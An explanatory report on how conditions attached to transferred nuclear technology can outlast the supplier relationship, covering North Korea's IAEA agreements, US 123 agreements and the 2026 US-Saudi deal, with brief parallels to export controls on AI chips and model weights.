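# Obligations attached to transferred technology that outlast the supplier relationship

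## What does it mean for an obligation to attach to a supplied item?

Governments and companies that supply sensitive technology often attach conditions to it. The buyer of a nuclear reactor, a missile or an advanced machine tool may have to promise to use it only for a stated purpose, to let inspectors see it, and to ask before passing it on. Many of these promises end when the two sides stop working together. Others hold for as long as the buyer has the item, even if the supplier is long gone and the buyer has left every relevant treaty. Nuclear suppliers have the most experience with these lasting terms. Exporters of arms and of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) use their own versions, and governments that restrict sales of AI hardware now have to consider whether similar terms could work for it.

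North Korea's IRT research reactor, at the Yongbyon nuclear site, illustrates the difference. The Soviet Union supplied it and wanted it under international inspection, according to Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010). Inspection mattered because both the fresh fuel and the spent fuel can be sources of bomb material. The fuel is uranium, often *enriched* uranium, in which a plant has raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Uranium enriched far enough can be used directly in a bomb. While the reactor runs, some of the remaining uranium turns into plutonium, the other main bomb material. The plutonium can't be used in a weapon until someone separates it from the spent fuel, which is called *reprocessing* (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

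In July 1977 North Korea therefore signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (IAEA, 1977) bars North Korea from any military use of the reactor, the Soviet material supplied for it, and any nuclear material produced from either, including later generations of that material. The IAEA would check compliance through *safeguards*, which are accounting, inspection and surveillance. The agreement has no expiry date or withdrawal clause. It remains in force until safeguards have ended on the reactor and all the material. Safeguards on the reactor end only when the IAEA determines that the reactor is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The Soviet Union did not sign the agreement, so its collapse in 1991 did not change the text.

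North Korea's second safeguards agreement followed from its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it had joined in 1985, apparently because the Soviets would not otherwise supply two more reactors. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and obliges every other member to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The resulting agreement, which the IAEA published as *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), was much wider than the first because it covered all of the country's peaceful nuclear activities. It was less durable, however, because Article 26 keeps it in force only as long as North Korea is party to the treaty. Article 23 suspended the reactor agreement while the new one was in force.

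In 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty gives every party a right to withdraw unilaterally (Joyner, 2012, *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*). Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) that Iranian members of parliament were debating its use in November 2026. North Korea still had the reactor after it left the treaty. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, wrote in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020) that the 1992 agreement lapsed and the 1977 agreement should then have come back into force.

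The duty in the 1992 agreement is a *membership-bound obligation*, which a state has only while it is party to a treaty or regime. The duty in the 1977 agreement is an *item-bound obligation*, which lasts as long as the recipient holds a supplied item or something made with it, regardless of which agreements the recipient still belongs to. *Exit* here means a recipient's withdrawal from an agreement or the end of the supply relationship for any other reason.

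A membership-bound obligation can still last a long time. Iran's general safeguards agreement depends on its membership in the NPT, so the collapse of the 2015 nuclear deal would not release Iran from it, as The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran* points out. Leaving the NPT would. North Korea argues that it has no such obligations because it is outside the treaty. The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026) quotes a September 2025 statement by its mission in Vienna that the IAEA has "no legal right" to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. BusinessWorld's *North Korea not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that its ambassador to the United Nations made a similar argument in May 2026. The argument has some force against a membership-bound claim, but it does not apply to the 1977 agreement, which North Korea signed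 eight years before it joined the NPT.

In practice the item-bound duty has achieved very little since the exit. Carlson calls the 1977 agreement dormant. The IAEA disagrees with him about which agreement applies. Its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) still calls on North Korea to carry out the 1992 agreement and treats the 1977 one as suspended. On either view North Korea must accept agency inspections at the reactor, but no inspector has been in the country since April 2009. Whether anyone can still check compliance with a duty is often a harder question than whether the duty survives exit.

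### Four carriers of a condition

A condition can pass from supplier to recipient through a promise by the recipient state, the supplier's own export law, a private contract or licence, or a technical control built into the item. Several of these may apply to one shipment. For example, the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024) states that an agreement between two governments does not remove the need for an export licence.

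In nuclear trade, the obligation rests mainly on a promise by the recipient state. The promise binds that state's government, which must then make its own laboratories and companies comply. The supplier state or the IAEA, whichever is the other party to the promise, can enforce it by diplomatic means. Under the 1977 agreement, the IAEA's governing board could call on North Korea to remedy a breach, could report the breach, and could take the further measures in the agency's statute. Either side could also bring a dispute before three arbitrators. The effect of exit depends on how the agreement is drafted. Obligations under British agreements typically last until the item is transferred to another party, the item is no longer usable for any nuclear activity, or both sides agree to release it. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act (text on GovInfo) similarly requires partners to guarantee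 safeguards for as long as they hold the items, regardless of how long the rest of the agreement lasts. A provision that keeps named duties in force after the rest of an agreement ends is called a *survival clause*.

Export law places obligations on the supplier state's own exporters, usually through licence conditions, and none on the recipient's government. A British company that wants to ship nuclear equipment has to name the end user, attach the end user's signed undertakings (similar to end-use certificates in the arms trade) and report the shipment. The authorities can refuse the licence or prosecute the exporter. These rules remain in force after a recipient's exit, and the supplier state can tighten them at any time without anyone's consent. But they are hard to enforce against a foreign holder with no assets, staff or business within the supplier state's reach. The main sanction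 is to withhold further supplies, which has little effect if supplies have already stopped. Some states claim that their export law still applies to goods once they are abroad, but other states do not always accept this claim.

The remaining two carriers come up often with AI, so some terms need defining first. *AI chips* are processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Developers use them, often thousands at a time, for *training*, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output fits the data. The resulting numbers are the *model weights*. They can be stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help.

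A private contract or licence binds whoever agreed to it, usually a company, and the supplier enforces it in court or by arbitration. A contract between two firms does not end merely because a state leaves a treaty, but it often ends with the business relationship, except for duties under a survival clause. The supplier may also be unable to find a court willing to enforce the contract in a country whose relations with the supplier's own have just broken down. Someone who buys the item from the first customer has not agreed to the contract. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a condition on goods can bind later owners, as a right of way over land does (a "servitude"), and a supplier would be unwise to rely on it.

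A technical control works without anyone having to promise anything. A designer could make a chip that stops working unless it receives a fresh authorisation every few months, or one that supports *location verification*, a technical check that the chip is in or near its authorised place. Such a control acts on whoever has the chip, including a thief. Enforcement depends on the mechanism and on whoever holds its keys. The end of the supplier relationship can strengthen or weaken the control. If the chip needs a signal from the supplier, the supplier can withhold it, so the control is strongest when the relationship fails. If the check depends on the holder's cooperation, such as providing a network connection or allowing an engineer to visit, it may stop working. The holder also then has plenty of time to dismantle the control, and no goodwill left to lose by doing so.

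### The usual conditions

Whatever carries them, the conditions themselves vary less than one might expect. Most supply arrangements draw on six.

- A limit on permitted use confines the item to agreed purposes; the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, the common rules of a club of exporting states, ask for a formal government assurance that excludes any use leading to a nuclear explosive.
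- Inspection allows the supplier, or a body such as the IAEA, to check where the item is and what the holder does with it.
- Consent to alteration makes the holder ask before turning the item into something more dangerous, as when a country wants to enrich or reprocess material under American conditions, which according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *US Nuclear Cooperation* takes a further arrangement on top of the basic agreement.
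- Consent to re-export makes the holder ask before sending the item to another country; nuclear and arms agreements call such a shipment a *retransfer*.
- Security terms oblige the holder to protect the item against theft and sabotage.
- A *right of return* lets the supplier demand the item back after a specified event, such as a nuclear test.

American officials call nuclear material under terms like these "obligated", as Hembree and Beacom explain in *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*.

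### Who is bound when the item moves

The word "obligated" and the phrase "attached to the item" are shorthand for a duty that a state or person owes because it holds the item, such as a reactor. The distinction between item and holder hardly matters while the item stays inside one country, since the government's promise covers everything under its jurisdiction. The 1977 agreement even required North Korea to settle arrangements with the IAEA before it moved listed material to an unlisted site on its own territory.

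The shorthand starts to mislead when an item crosses a border. The first holder's duty typically ends when the item properly leaves the country, and the next holder takes on a duty only if another rule binds it. Suppliers try to include that rule in the first holder's promise. North Korea could send the reactor or its material abroad only once the IAEA had arranged to safeguard it there. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly expects the recipient of a retransfer to give the same formal assurances that the original supplier required. The result is a chain of separate promises, each of which somebody has to obtain. An army that captures the item, or a smuggler who buys it, has made no promise. The supplier can still hold the first recipient responsible for losing the item, and may also be able to rely on export law or a technical control.

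The link to a physical object is even looser for uranium. Batches from different suppliers mix during processing and nobody can tell the atoms apart, so the obligations attach to a quantity in an account. Hembree and Beacom describe how two facilities can swap obligations between equivalent batches without moving the uranium.

### Properties that decide how long a condition lasts

The same wording can work well for one item and fail for another, depending largely on whether the item can be counted. British rules for exporters cover material and know-how in one document but treat them differently. For nuclear material, the exporter reports gross mass, net mass and the masses of the elements and isotopes. For technology and software, the guidance does not require an exact quantity, and a licence applicant may give a range such as 100 to 999 transfers. The requirements differ because plutonium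 can be weighed, while a set of design documents has no natural unit. AI chips can be counted because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, but model weights, like design documents, have no natural unit.

A right of return is much less useful for model weights than for hardware, because weights can be copied. A state that ships a reactor back to its supplier no longer has it, but a company that returns a disk of weights may have kept copies. Inspectors can't rule this out, because they can only establish that there were no copies in the places they searched.

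An item-bound obligation can end when the item is used up. Under North Korea's 1992 agreement, safeguards stop on material once the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, has been diluted past any relevant use, or has become practicably irrecoverable. But using an item can also produce a new item. Reactor fuel leaves plutonium behind, which is why the 1977 agreement covers later generations of material. Plutonium from a supplied reactor is a *derived product*, something made with or from a supplied item, and so is a model trained on supplied chips. The chips will fail or fall out of date within some years, but the model's weights do not wear out, and their holder can move them to newer machines.

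The last property is whether the item keeps running without the supplier. The IRT reactor depended on Soviet fuel, and in the year to August 2024 the IAEA saw no sign of it operating. North Korea built another reactor at the same site that burns natural uranium, so it needs no enriched fuel from abroad, and it showed signs of running for most of that year. The IAEA did not explain the difference, which may be due as much to the IRT's age as to its fuel. Still, a supplier whose fuel the recipient cannot replace has leverage that does not depend on any clause. AI chips, once installed, need no fuel from their maker, though they do need repairs and software updates, and model weights will run on any suitable hardware. A cloud customer, by contrast, rents time on chips that stay with the provider. The provider can end the service at once, but the customer keeps whatever it has already made and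 downloaded.

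## How do US nuclear cooperation agreements bind a recipient after cooperation ends?

Before an American company can ship a reactor or its fuel, the United States needs a framework agreement with the buyer's government, called a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it. Twenty-six are in place, according to Menton (2026) in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*.

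Section 123a lists nine requirements that a proposed agreement must include. They limit what American negotiators may sign, while the recipient owes only what is in its own agreement. The president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine, but Congress must then pass a resolution of approval before the agreement can take effect. The table lists the requirements as they apply to a country without recognised nuclear weapons. "Special nuclear material" in the Act means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium.

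| Requirement | What the agreement must contain | Wording on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards on supplied items | Safeguards on all supplied material and equipment, and on special nuclear material used in or produced through them | As long as the item is under the partner's jurisdiction or control, even if the agreement has ended |
| 2. Safeguards on everything else | IAEA safeguards on all the country's peaceful nuclear activities | A condition of continued American supply |
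| 3. Peaceful use | No use for nuclear explosives, research on them, or any other military purpose | None |
| 4. Right of return | An American right to demand supplied items back, with the special nuclear material produced through them, after certain events | None |
| 5. Retransfer | No transfer to unauthorised persons or out of the country without American consent | None |
| 6. Physical security | Adequate protection of the material | None |
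| 7. Reprocessing and enrichment | Neither without prior American approval, and no other alteration of the most sensitive materials | None |
| 8. Storage | Plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 per cent only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance | None |
| 9. Sensitive technology | All of these terms also apply to material and facilities made with supplied sensitive technology | None of its own |

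Only the safeguards guarantee is expressly written to outlast the agreement. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, it holds whether or not the agreement is "terminated or suspended for any reason". Kerr and Nikitin summarise this as safeguards "in perpetuity", a common description that is slightly too strong. The duty lasts while the item "remains under the jurisdiction or control of the cooperating party", so it ends for that party once the item has lawfully gone abroad or been used up. Either jurisdiction or control is enough. If a criminal gang steals fuel inside the country, the duty continues because the government still has jurisdiction over the fuel, even though it has lost control of it. A partner that permanently loses a site to a neighbour may lose both, which would end the duty.

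The wider safeguards requirement, by contrast, is a condition of "continued United States nuclear supply", so a partner that has stopped buying loses nothing under the agreement by refusing it. The NPT would usually still require such a country to accept the same inspections, but if it also left the treaty, only the guarantee for supplied items would remain.

### Do consent rights survive?

A *consent right* is the supplier's right to approve or refuse a later act, such as reprocessing or transfer to a third party. The Atomic Energy Act requires cooperation agreements to include three consent rights, covering retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment, and storage. None of the three paragraphs that set out these requirements contains language keeping the right in force after the agreement ends.

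Congress wrote a survival clause for safeguards alone, which suggests that it left the duration of the other promises to the negotiators. Another reading is that those promises continue, because they have no time limit. A guarantee that no supplied material "will be reprocessed" without approval does not sound like one that lapses after thirty years, when the material will still exist. General treaty law favours the first reading. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty releases the parties from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise or they agree otherwise. A careful supplier therefore includes the consent rights in the agreement's own survival clause, usually in the article on duration and termination.

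The US agreement with India entered into force in December 2008. If it ends, Article 16 keeps in force the articles on reprocessing and enrichment, storage and retransfer, physical protection, peaceful use, IAEA safeguards and the settlement of disputes. They continue as long as any item subject to them remains in the country's territory or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. They can end earlier for nuclear material if both governments agree that it is no longer usable for any activity relevant to safeguards. The American consent rights over material in India therefore survive because of Article 16 rather than Section 123.

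One passage that remains in force after cooperation ends favours India. It provides for an Indian safeguards agreement with the IAEA that would allow "corrective measures" to keep civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. The agreement does not define those measures, so India could argue that they include some relaxation of its remaining duties. The United States would certainly disagree.

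The 1988 agreement with Japan also preserves the main controls after suspension or termination, including safeguards, peaceful use and the consent rights. It keeps these articles in force as far as they apply but, unlike the agreement with India, does not describe when they stop applying. The two agreements probably have much the same effect in practice, because a duty to ask before reprocessing American fuel cannot apply when there is no such fuel left.

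These clauses matter even when the parties have no dispute, because agreements can expire. Kerr and Nikitin list initial terms that run from fifteen years for Turkey to fifty for Indonesia. The Indian agreement lasts forty years and then renews automatically every decade. The agreements with China, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not provide for renewal, so the parties would have to negotiate a new agreement and send it to Congress. A reactor can outlive a thirty-year agreement, and its spent fuel certainly will. An agreement could lapse just because two legislatures were slow to act, while the plutonium in the recipient's storage ponds remained as dangerous as before.

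### How the United States gives consent

Under Section 131 of the Act, the United States usually gives consent through a *subsequent arrangement*, a further agreement or approval within the framework of the main one. The Secretary of Energy must determine in writing that the arrangement will not harm American defence and security, publish the determination, and wait at least fifteen days. If any of the responsible agencies thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department must also prepare a formal assessment.

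Reprocessing gets closer scrutiny. The Secretary must report the reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and normally wait fifteen days of congressional session. For a plant that had not reprocessed spent fuel before 10 March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must also judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase proliferation risk. The main test is "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn that material had gone missing well before the country could make it into a bomb. For plants that were already working, the Secretary need only "attempt to ensure" such warning.

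Japan was the first case. In August 1978 the Department of Energy told Congress of a Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and the United States approved it. For ten years the United States approved similar requests one at a time. A new agreement in 1988 replaced these approvals with thirty years of advance consent to transfers of spent fuel to Europe. A separate arrangement covered the return of the separated plutonium by sea. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the United States also consented in advance to Japan's own civilian reprocessing.

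Critics of the 1988 agreement with Japan thought that granting consent decades in advance gave the consent right away. Officials in 1988 could only guess what Japanese politics or reprocessing technology would be like in 2010, and the timely-warning test seems to require a judgement about a particular plant and particular inspection methods. But the Act requires "prior approval" and does not limit each approval to one shipment. Utilities also have to plan their fuel decades ahead, and a customer that must ask permission for every cask of spent fuel has a good reason to find another supplier. The United States kept the power to suspend the advance consent in exceptional cases, such as a Japanese withdrawal from the NPT.

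Congress did not block the agreement. Legally, its defenders seem to be right that the United States kept its rights, since it can still suspend its consent. But it lost considerable practical control. Japan once had to wait for approval in each case, whereas the United States must now find grounds to intervene and then act against an ally with a working industry and a large investment. The agreement's thirty-year term ended in July 2018, but the agreement and the advance consent given to Japan continue until one party terminates the agreement.

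The Indian arrangement is narrower. The main agreement gave consent in principle to reprocess American-supplied material, but only in a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. A subsequent arrangement of July 2010 set the procedures for two such facilities and allowed American officials to visit them to check physical protection. Any further plant to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors would need another arrangement and another review by Congress. Limiting consent to named plants, or to a set number of them, gives the recipient some certainty and lets the supplier decide later about any others.

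### The right of return

Section 123a requires cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to demand the return of supplied material and equipment if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive device or "terminates or abrogates" an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards. The right also covers special nuclear material that the partner produced with the supplied items.

A partner that obstructs inspectors or secretly diverts material violates its safeguards agreement without necessarily ending it, so the violation may not trigger the US right to demand the return of supplied items. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to stop exports after such violations, unless the president waives the ban, but the ban doesn't affect items already in the country. Negotiators can agree on a broader right of return than the legal minimum, but they don't have to.

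Withdrawal from the NPT is a harder case. A country's general safeguards agreement ends with its NPT membership. The United States could argue that the country had terminated the safeguards agreement by withdrawing, and the country could reply that the agreement had expired under its own terms. A well-drafted cooperation agreement would avoid this dispute by listing withdrawal as a trigger.

India's agreement allows returns in more circumstances but sets more conditions. Either party may require the return of supplied items once cooperation has ceased for any reason. That party must give notice by the date the agreement terminates, consult the other party, with special regard to keeping reactors running, and pay fair market value and removal costs. Article 16 does not preserve the termination provisions after the agreement ends, so if the United States misses the notice deadline, it probably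 loses the right to ask for the items back, though it keeps its consent rights and its safeguards guarantee.

Even a perfectly drafted right of return only entitles the supplier to demand the items back. The host still has to give access to the site, load the material and let it leave. Fresh fuel is fairly easy to ship, but spent fuel needs heavy shielded casks and somewhere willing to receive it, and nobody is going to dismantle a radioactive power reactor and ship it overseas. For a large reactor, the right is mainly useful for recovering the fuel and as a ground for refusing further dealings with the host.

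### Changing the terms of older agreements

Most of these requirements date from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. By then the United States had many agreements with weaker terms. Congress could not change a foreign government's commitments by passing an American law, so it told the president to seek renegotiation and used future supply as leverage.

The new export licensing rules also applied to existing partners. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted more American exports now had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, even if its agreement did not require them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses these exports, could approve a new one only if IAEA safeguards applied to the items the country had already received and to the special nuclear material produced from them.

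This worked only on partners that wanted further supplies. The European Atomic Energy Community, which handles nuclear trade for the European Union's members, signed its new agreement in November 1995, more than seventeen years after the Act. India refused the wider safeguards, which led to a long dispute over fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur. A supplier can attach new conditions to future shipments, but to attach them to goods already abroad, it needs either the recipient's agreement or something the recipient still wants.

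### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The newest 123 agreement, between the United States and Saudi Arabia, involves most of these issues. The two countries' ministers signed it and a bilateral safeguards agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent both to Congress on 24 August. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes them as the legal foundation of a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership".

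The US-Saudi agreement had not entered into force by early December 2026. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicted that it would later that month. Congress has ninety days to review such an agreement, not counting days when either chamber is in a long recess. If Congress adjourned for good before the ninety days ended, the count would restart in the new Congress, where the Democrats will hold both houses. Two Democratic senators have forced a vote on a resolution to block the agreement. Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported on 1 December that the senators expected the vote within days, and that the resolution was unlikely to pass. It would also need enough votes to override a presidential veto. Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which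 several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

The US-Saudi agreement has a term of thirty years. According to a brief by FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, it sets the usual conditions: Saudi Arabia may not use what it receives for military purposes, and it needs American consent to retransfer items, reprocess spent fuel or alter sensitive material. Because the president has not exempted the agreement from Section 123a, it must also guarantee that safeguards on supplied items will continue after it ends. Whether the consent rights also continue depends on the termination article of the text that Congress is reviewing, House Document 119-191. This question has received little attention, and Menton's long list of questions for Congress does not include what happens to the controls after thirty years.

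### Safeguards at selected sites

Much of the criticism concerns inspections. The NPT already obliges Saudi Arabia to accept ordinary IAEA safeguards. More than 140 states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, shorter notice and access to places the state has not declared. Saudi Arabia refused the Protocol, and the United States negotiated the bilateral safeguards agreement instead. The IAEA would carry out the agreement, and its governing board must approve it before nuclear cooperation begins.

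Under the US-Saudi arrangement, inspectors could visit a covered site at twenty-four hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would have to describe the buildings used for joint work, report its imports from the United States, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. But the arrangement would cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association points out that Saudi uranium mines might fall outside it, and that it appears to give inspectors no right to visit a suspected secret plant elsewhere.

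American officials told reporters that the deal's additional safeguards more than make up for any shortcomings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Menton quotes the head of the IAEA describing them as "added layers of very stringent verification". The American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal* quotes Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, as saying that the agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". The officials may well be right when it comes to checking whether someone has diverted American fuel from a declared site, since an inspector who can arrive within a day is a serious obstacle. But the critics have the stronger case when it comes to finding undeclared sites, and a government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to build such a site.

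The guarantee in Section 123a covers "safeguards as set forth in the agreement for cooperation". If that includes the bilateral measures, short-notice visits to American-supplied reactors should continue after the thirty years. If it means only basic IAEA safeguards, the bilateral measures last as long as their own text provides. Because of the site limit, neither reading covers a plant that Saudi Arabia later builds without American help.

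### Enrichment and the black box

The US-Saudi agreement sets out how the two governments could agree to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, but does not itself grant permission. Uranium supplied under the agreement, or produced with supplied equipment, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. A plant with American technology could then enrich uranium up to 5 per cent, the usual range for power reactors. A second study could lead to enrichment up to 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade (about 90 per cent).

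Defenders of the agreement can fairly say that the United States has kept its consent right. The agreement does not require it to supply enrichment technology, and Wright told reporters that there was "no reason in the near term" to enrich in a country with no reactors. A ban on enrichment is also not the norm in US agreements. Only two of the twenty-six in place, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, meet the so-called gold standard, which combines such a ban with the Additional Protocol. Supporters add that Russia or China might otherwise win the business and impose fewer conditions.

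Critics reply that other agreements contain only a general requirement to seek US consent, while the Saudi agreement describes how consent could be obtained. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". The Arms Control Association also doubts that Russia or China would supply enrichment technology, since neither has done so despite existing cooperation with the kingdom. Concessions to Saudi Arabia could also weaken the promise the Emirates made in 2009, because their agreement allows for revision if a neighbour gets better terms from the United States.

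Press reports describe the possible plant as a *black box*, which the United States would build and run on Saudi soil without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the isotopes. The host would get enriched uranium without learning how to make the machines. The worry is that staff with access could take the technology, as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did in the 1970s when he learned centrifuge technology and stole blueprints while working for a European enrichment company (Washington Examiner, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, with or without a black box.

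Such a plant would be a technical control on knowledge, but some knowledge would still get out. The Arms Control Association mentions the joint study itself, the information that a Saudi nuclear regulator might need, and the details that Saudi Arabia would have to declare to the IAEA. The last two are hard to restrict because the regulator and the inspectors have good reasons to need the information.

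If relations broke down, Saudi Arabia could nationalise the plant, as the *Washington Examiner* article notes it did with the American-owned oil company Aramco in 1980. The safeguards guarantee would still apply to the machines and the uranium after the American staff left, and the United States could demand both back if Saudi Arabia ended its IAEA safeguards agreement. Saudi engineers might not be able to run the plant for long without foreign spare parts and expertise. But they could take the centrifuges apart immediately and study them for as long as they had them, and the US right to demand the equipment back would not cover what they learned.

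*The Wall Street Journal* reported, according to the Arms Control Association, that Saudi Arabia could develop its own enrichment or turn to another supplier after ten years if the study does not support an American-built plant. Details may be in one of two confidential side letters. If the resulting plant used no American material, equipment or technology, the item-bound conditions would not apply to it. American consent would then matter only to the extent that Saudi Arabia still wanted American fuel, reactors or goodwill.

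## What do the IAEA and the Nuclear Suppliers Group add if a state leaves its treaties?

A supplier that obtains a lasting guarantee of safeguards, as American law requires, usually relies on the IAEA to carry out the inspections. But a country's promise to its supplier does not entitle the IAEA to inspect anything. The agency needs its own agreement with the country, and membership of the agency does not count as one, as the IAEA explained in *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989). What happens after a state leaves the NPT therefore depends heavily on which safeguards agreements it still has.

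### Two kinds of safeguards agreement

Nearly every NPT member without nuclear weapons has a *comprehensive* safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model text is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153. These agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, but only while the state is party to the NPT. Examples include North Korea's 1992 agreement and Iran's, which has been in force since May 1974.

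The older kind of agreement is *item-specific*. It covers the reactors, fuel and other items on an agreed inventory, along with any plutonium or similar material that comes from them. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), or INFCIRC/66, sets out the rules. The items are usually imports, and the supplier state sometimes signs the agreement too. Coverage can be very narrow. In Israel, which has never joined the NPT, the IAEA listed safeguards in 1989 on one small research reactor and some American heavy water (which certain reactors need to run), but none on the larger reactor in the Negev desert.

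For the items it covers, an item-specific agreement is stricter than a comprehensive one. It prohibits any military use, including as submarine fuel. In 1975 the head of the IAEA told its governing board that the ban also covered all nuclear explosive devices, including those said to be for peaceful purposes. A comprehensive agreement prohibits only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. A state may take material out of safeguards for another military use if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

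### Tying duration to use

Under the 1968 rules, the expiry of a safeguards agreement is one of the events that end safeguards on nuclear material. This was a serious gap, because an agreement with a twenty-year term could release from safeguards a reactor that had another twenty years to run, together with all the plutonium it had made.

In 1973 the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a policy, known by its document number GOV/1621, that closed this gap for agreements drafted to follow it. According to the IAEA, the Board agreed that an item-specific agreement should last for as long as the state actually uses the supplied items. It also agreed that the parties' rights and obligations should continue for supplied nuclear material, and for plutonium and similar material made with supplied items, until the agency has ended safeguards on that material. Without the second rule, a state could shut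 down a supplied reactor and keep the plutonium it had produced free of inspection.

North Korea's 1977 agreement has no end date and fits this policy closely. The Board could not change agreements governments had already signed, so an older agreement with a fixed term would presumably have needed an amendment to comply.

The agency can still end safeguards on particular material in several ways:

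- The material has gone back to the original supplier. If the state improved it in the meantime, someone must first have separated out any plutonium made in it, or safeguards on that plutonium must have ended.
- The material has gone to another country where suitable safeguards will apply. If it later comes back, so do the original safeguards.
- The agency finds the material consumed, diluted or irrecoverable, as under North Korea's 1992 agreement.
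- The state places an equivalent quantity of the same element under safeguards as a substitute.
- The state wants uranium for something like alloys or ceramics, and agrees terms with the agency.

A state may also ask the agency to exempt small amounts, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium, or all the plutonium from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. But leaving the NPT does not end safeguards on anything under an item-specific agreement that follows the 1973 policy.

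### Suspension and revival

Many states signed item-specific agreements before they joined the NPT. Once they had comprehensive agreements as well, the IAEA would have been applying two sets of rules to the same reactor. The 1972 model text therefore offers a suspension clause to any state that wants one. The mechanism has four steps:

1. A state accepts item-specific safeguards on a supplied reactor, as North Korea did in 1977.
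2. It joins the NPT and brings a comprehensive agreement into force. The agency stops applying safeguards under the older agreement, but that agreement does not end.
3. The state withdraws from the NPT after the required three months' notice, and its comprehensive agreement ends.
4. The suspension was to last only "while the Agreement is in force", so it ends too, and the older agreement applies again.

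The model text does not spell out the fourth step. It does not require anyone to declare that the older agreement is back in force, and it sets no deadline for inspections to resume. The agreement's revival follows from the word "suspended", which is hard to read any other way, but a government would have some room to dispute that reading.

Restarting an item-specific agreement after a long suspension may also be difficult in practice. Under a comprehensive agreement the agency checks all the country's nuclear material, but an item-specific agreement requires an inventory of the supplied items and whatever came from them. The agency might have to rebuild that inventory with the help of a government that has just withdrawn from its treaties.

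If the state received help from the IAEA itself under a *project agreement*, one promise stays in force throughout under the model text, which is not to use the items for any military purpose.

### North Korea's research reactor

North Korea first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA had caught it doing undeclared plutonium work. It suspended the withdrawal that June, just before it would have taken effect, and completed it in January 2003. By the reasoning above, the 1977 agreement on the Soviet-supplied reactor then came back into force, and Carlson takes this view.

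The IAEA's position that the 1992 comprehensive agreement still applies is easier to understand given that NPT members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Ford, a former American official who worked on non-proliferation, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that it has never been clear whether members accept that the country fully left. He reports that North Korea's name plate stayed behind the chair's desk at NPT conferences, because displaying it would have signalled that the country was still a member and discarding it would have signalled that the withdrawal was valid. If the withdrawal was not valid, the 1992 agreement remains in force and the 1977 agreement remains suspended.

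The IAEA would also lose a lot by relying on the 1977 agreement, because it would in effect concede that North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would give up its claim to inspect all of the country's peaceful nuclear activities in exchange for a claim to inspect one old research reactor and its material. The second reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea built itself, would fall outside the 1977 agreement unless it used material that the agreement covers. An obligation tied to specific items can therefore go unused because invoking it would weaken a broader claim.

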